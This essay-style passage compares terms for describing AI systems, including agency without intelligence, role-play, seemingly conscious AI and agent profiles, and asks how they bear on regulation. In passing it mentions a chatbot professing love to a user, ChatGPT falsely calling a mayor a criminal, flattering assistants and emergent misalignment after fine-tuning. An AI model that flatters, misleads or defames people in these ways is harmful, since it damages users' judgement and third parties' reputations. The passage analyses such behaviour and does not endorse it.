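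The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) that engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to understand anything. A sea wave changes the world but can't learn to do anything different, whereas a language model can improve with feedback. The phrase "agency without intelligence" is a useful reminder that a system can change someone's life without understanding the conversation. However, it applies to chess engines, feed-ranking algorithms and chatbots, so it doesn't help predict how their effects will differ.

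Using the phrase also means taking a side on whether AI has a mind. Floridi wrote that language models "do not think, reason or understand", and supported this partly with mistakes such as ChatGPT's failure to name "Laura's mother's only daughter". The best models now rarely make such mistakes. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* denies that the systems lack intelligence and questions whether they are agents. More recently, Floridi has suggested asking what kind of agency AI is rather than whether it really thinks, according to Moritz College of Law's lecture notice *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*. That question would be more neutral, but the notice still describes the systems as acting without any understanding.

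*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character, so that people can use ordinary words like "wants" and "believes" about it without implying that the software is like a person. The paper separates the character from the "simulator", which is the language model and surrounding software that produce the character. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it loved him. On this account, the conversation had drifted towards a familiar kind of story, and the model continued it in the role of a rejected lover.

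Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character is unsettled at first and narrows down as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object might choose a kettle and stick to it. A simple chatbot doesn't choose an object, and only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, reads the solution and regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object.

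Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot could overcome this limitation by writing the object down in a hidden monologue. Current models that keep their private reasoning between turns can do that. The account also concerns models before post-training, the stage in which companies give their products a much more stable character. It still helps explain how a prompt can change a chatbot's manner so much, as when a persona doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for a person. It is less useful for describing consequences, because an email that a chatbot sends while playing a character still reaches a real person. Shanahan and colleagues say that in such cases the distinction between playing a role and really acting starts to look "a little moot".

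Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, coined a term for systems that people are likely to mistake for conscious beings. Suleyman (2025), in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, lists eight ingredients:

- fluent language
- an empathetic personality
- memory
- claims of subjective experience
- a sense of self
- apparent motives of its own
- the ability to set goals and plan
- autonomy

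Suleyman thinks developers could combine these using existing models, prompts and ordinary code, without expensive new pretraining. The term therefore applies to a product rather than its underlying model, and it is most useful for anticipating emotional attachment and campaigns for AI rights. He insists that such a system would not be conscious, but people can use his definition without agreeing, because it concerns only how the system appears.

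Each feature on the list may strengthen the impression of a mind, but requiring all of them would set too high a threshold. ELIZA had at most a crude form of the first, and people still told it their secrets. The warmth experiment supports treating the features separately, since making one model warmer increased participants' belief that AI is conscious even though the model's memory and autonomy stayed the same.

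The social-centred approach of Wang, Cooper and Eby is more a list of things to examine than a label. It covers both users and non-users of a system, relations between people and institutions as well as between people and machines, and both short-term and long-term effects. One of their cases shows that ChatGPT can damage a person's reputation whether or not that person uses it. Voters told Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, that ChatGPT was describing him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal, when he was the whistleblower who had exposed it.

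In their college case, the harm can also fall on students who never used ChatGPT. In early 2023, OpenAI released a detector that caught 26% of AI-written text but also flagged 9% of human writing. Suppose a class hands in 100 essays, 20 of them written by AI. The detector would flag about 5 of the AI-written essays and about 7 of the 80 written by students, so most of the flagged students would be innocent. Wang, Cooper and Eby cite research that such detectors often misclassified essays by people whose first language isn't English.

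The approach is best for assessing a system's impact before or during its release. It can't replace a short description, because it may take months of interviews and observation.

| Proposal | Helps predict effects? | Covers simple and broad systems? | Observable? | Separates model from deployment? | Leaves mind open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | A little | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
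| Transformative AI | No, it names the effect | Yes | Mostly afterwards | Partly | Yes |
| Agency without intelligence | A little | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Role-play | For conversations | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Seemingly conscious AI | For attachment | No | Mostly | Yes | Not as Suleyman uses it |
| Social-centred approach | It suggests where to look | Yes | Yes, with fieldwork | Yes | Yes |

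Two other phrases meet some of these criteria. "Cultural and social technology" draws attention to institutions, but it is too broad to distinguish one chatbot from another. "Strange intelligence" describes a pattern of ability rather than an effect on people.

### A profile instead of a label

No single term passes every test, which is a reason to describe systems with several measures. The Levels of AGI framework does this for ability. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions.

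Autonomy is how far the agent can act without direction or oversight. Goal complexity ranges from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the agent must balance and order. Generality ranges from one task, such as a single game, to every mental task people can do.

Efficacy, the remaining dimension, combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. An agent might act in a simulation, in the physical world, or in a "mediated" environment, where it affects the world only through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same efficacy rating, 3, to an agent with limited powers in the physical world and an agent with intermediate powers in a mediated environment.

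| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car is less general than either language model but scores at least as high on the other three dimensions. Using generality to decide which system needs the closest supervision would rank the car behind both language models, although it is the only one of the four systems that can run someone over. The two language models are equally general but differ on the other dimensions, which shows what tools can add. These ratings are from early 2025, and current agents would probably score higher.

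The framework is much less useful for describing how systems affect people. Its mediated environments include people only as intermediaries who carry out or interpret what the agent produces. It does not measure whether they trust the agent, feel attached to it or change their minds because of it. The warm and cold versions of the model in the attachment experiment would get identical profiles, as would a flattering assistant and a blunt one.

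Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't treat the number of users as a separate dimension either. They say that building agents into services with hundreds of millions of users causes "dramatic spikes in efficacy", but their efficacy table doesn't account for this. A chatbot would score 2 whether it had a thousand users or a hundred million.

They also consider highly specialised agents unlikely to have systemic effects across several sectors. Feed-ranking algorithms are a plausible exception, because the same ranking can influence journalism, advertising and elections. Other accounts of agency also describe the agent but not the people around it. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025), for example, proposes a profile based on goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons.

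### Five systems compared

A profile for social effects could keep breadth and autonomy and add measures that involve people. The following table illustrates such a profile using existing terms, but it is not an established framework. It describes typical or imagined systems, and question marks indicate guesses. The autonomy entries for the chess engine and the companion app follow Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5.

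| | Chess engine | Feed ranker | Companion app on a small model | Widely used general assistant | Unreleased model used only for mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One game | One task | Many topics, little depth? | Very wide | Wide, but in use for one subject |
| Reliability | Very high at chess | Moderate? | Low on facts? | High on average, but uneven | High, if a program checks the proofs |
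| Autonomy | Intermediate | High? | Partial | Intermediate or higher | High? |
| Conversational form | None | None | Chat with a fixed character | Chat | Little? |
| Reach | Millions? | Hundreds of millions? | Tens of thousands? | Hundreds of millions | Dozens of staff? |
| User reliance | Low outside chess? | High for news? | High among regular users? | Varies widely | High within the team? |
| Uptake by institutions | Chess clubs and broadcasters? | Newsrooms and campaigns adapt to it? | Almost none? | Common in science and press offices | Journals publish its results? |
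| Who controls the tuning | Its programmers? | The platform? | The app's owner? | The developer? | The developer? |

Reach is the best-supported entry in the general assistant's row. Ghosh and colleagues report that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had billions of monthly users by late 2025.

The label "narrow AI" groups the chess engine with the feed ranker, even though their social effects differ. A bad change to the chess engine would give some players worse advice about their games. The experiment on X suggests that if the platform changes its ranking to favour hostile posts, users' feelings towards the other party will cool within about a week, and most of them may not notice.

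The general assistant and the mathematics model are another misleading pair, because both have general capabilities and might even be the same model. But making the assistant more flattering could affect the judgment of millions of people, while a more flattering mathematics model would annoy a few researchers and wouldn't help a false proof pass a computer check.

Such groupings could lead to bad rules. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a society that lets narrow systems, "such as social media algorithms", affect the public freely but requires consent before an AGI does anything that affects a person. Under that rule, the feed ranker could keep influencing hundreds of millions of people, while an assistant that counted as AGI would need permission to send a single email. The scenario's description also says that the line between narrow AI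 and AGI is "always a judgement call".

A profile, unlike a label, can also combine the rate of an effect with the number of people exposed to it. In the warmth experiment, replacing a cold model with a warm one produced a possible sign of dependency in about one extra person in 23. Suppose the companion app has 20,000 regular users, and the general assistant has 300 million users, of whom 1 million talk to it every weekday about personal matters. If both companies made the same change and the result carried over, this sign would appear in about 870 more app users and 43,000 more assistant users. The app's users might be lonelier and more vulnerable, which would raise the first figure, but most of the people affected would probably still be using the assistant.

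The user numbers in that example are invented, and results from four weeks with paid volunteers may not hold in ordinary life. But the calculation shows which facts a regulator would need to ask for. The companies already know how many people use their products every day and could estimate how many discuss personal matters.

### Whether profiles are too complicated

A legislator could reasonably object that eight attributes won't fit into a statute. Reliance and institutional uptake are hard to measure, and both can change after a single update. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that an agent's profile changes when developers give it new tools or memory, and recommend reassessing each deployment regularly, which would be expensive.

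A law rarely needs the whole profile, however. Its drafters can pick the attribute most directly related to the harm they want to prevent, as Europe did with the number of users and California did with the ability to meet social needs. Wang, Selbst and colleagues recommend that laws focus on uses and impacts, and use technical measures such as computing power sparingly. They point out that one model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help programmers, with risks that include unsuitable content, breaches of client confidentiality and insecure code. A single rule for the model has to ignore these details, so it is "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

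The drawback of this advice is that computing power is much easier to measure than a use or an impact. Wang, Selbst and colleagues allow technical measures when the benefits justify them and the alternatives are worse.

Short labels do help public debate, because they get people to notice a subject. The term "AGI" gave scattered researchers a common goal, which a table of attributes could not have done. But specific names can be short too. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that debates about AI in general overlook how varied the systems are, and it sorts military AI into kinds such as decision support, autonomous weapons and swarms. A general who takes bad advice from a program poses a different problem from a drone that chooses its own target. "Companion chatbot" and "feed-ranking algorithm" also fit in a headline, and readers learn more from them than from "narrow AI".

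### Dangers that come from capability

The worry that social terms distract from what a system can do is harder to answer. A model that can break into a power grid's software is dangerous even if only one person uses it and nobody likes talking to it. Lazar wrote mainly about the social effects of agents, but also warned that agents could lead to autonomous cyber attackers more dangerous than any before.

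The table of five systems has this weakness. If the mathematics model found a way to break a widely used encryption method, it could affect billions of people who had never heard of it. But someone who read only the rows for reach and conversation might ignore the model, because it has the smallest reach and little conversation. None of the eight attributes shows this risk, because "breadth" and "reliability" don't identify which skills are hazardous.

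A social profile should therefore accompany tests for dangerous capabilities, never replace them, because a system can pass one kind of assessment and fail the other. Regulators have limited staff, so examining AI companions could still leave them less time for cyberattacks. How they should divide their time depends on how likely and how severe the harms are, which they cannot determine by choosing better terms.

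The old labels are not much more useful for identifying dangerous capabilities. A model that could only design toxins would be narrow and extremely dangerous, while a mediocre general assistant could be safe in this respect. But generality matters when the danger comes from combining skills, as it might for an agent that has to plan an attack, write the code and deceive an employee.

### Where "narrow" and "general" remain the right words

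"Narrow" and "general" are still good words for questions about the range of tasks a system can do, and testing is one of the clearest examples. A bank that builds a model to predict which borrowers will repay can set aside 10,000 past loans during training, then compare the model's predictions with what happened. Wang, Selbst and colleagues explain that this test has an obvious target and a limited scope, and that other evaluators can repeat it. No set of known answers covers everything people will ask a general assistant, so evaluators have to choose sample tasks.

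The distinction also helps lawmakers avoid demands that make sense for only one kind of system. A New Mexico bill discussed by Wang, Selbst and colleagues would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. The bank could list a borrower's income and debts, but the developer of a language model couldn't produce a comparable list for a poem.

Buyers and designers also need the distinction. A hospital that only wants to find tumours in scans, for example, may have no reason to buy a system that can also discuss politics. Wang, Cooper and Eby suggest asking early in a project whether a narrow system would solve the problem with less disruption than a chatbot. In *The myth of the monolith*, Kerry and Mishra (2025) also find it useful to separate purpose-built systems such as AlphaFold from general-purpose language models, and note that developers are still building both.

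"General" is also a reasonable word in forecasts about employment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect that agents able to do more kinds of work could displace a larger share of workers. Actual displacement will also depend on cost, reliability and employers' choices, but a system's breadth limits how many jobs it could take over.

It helps to specify whether a word describes the model or its current use. Wang, Selbst and colleagues still call a model general-purpose after a company has fine-tuned it for a single prediction task. The experiments on emergent misalignment support that choice, because narrow fine-tuning also changed how models behaved on other subjects. "A general model with a narrow use" describes such a product more accurately than "general" or "narrow" alone.
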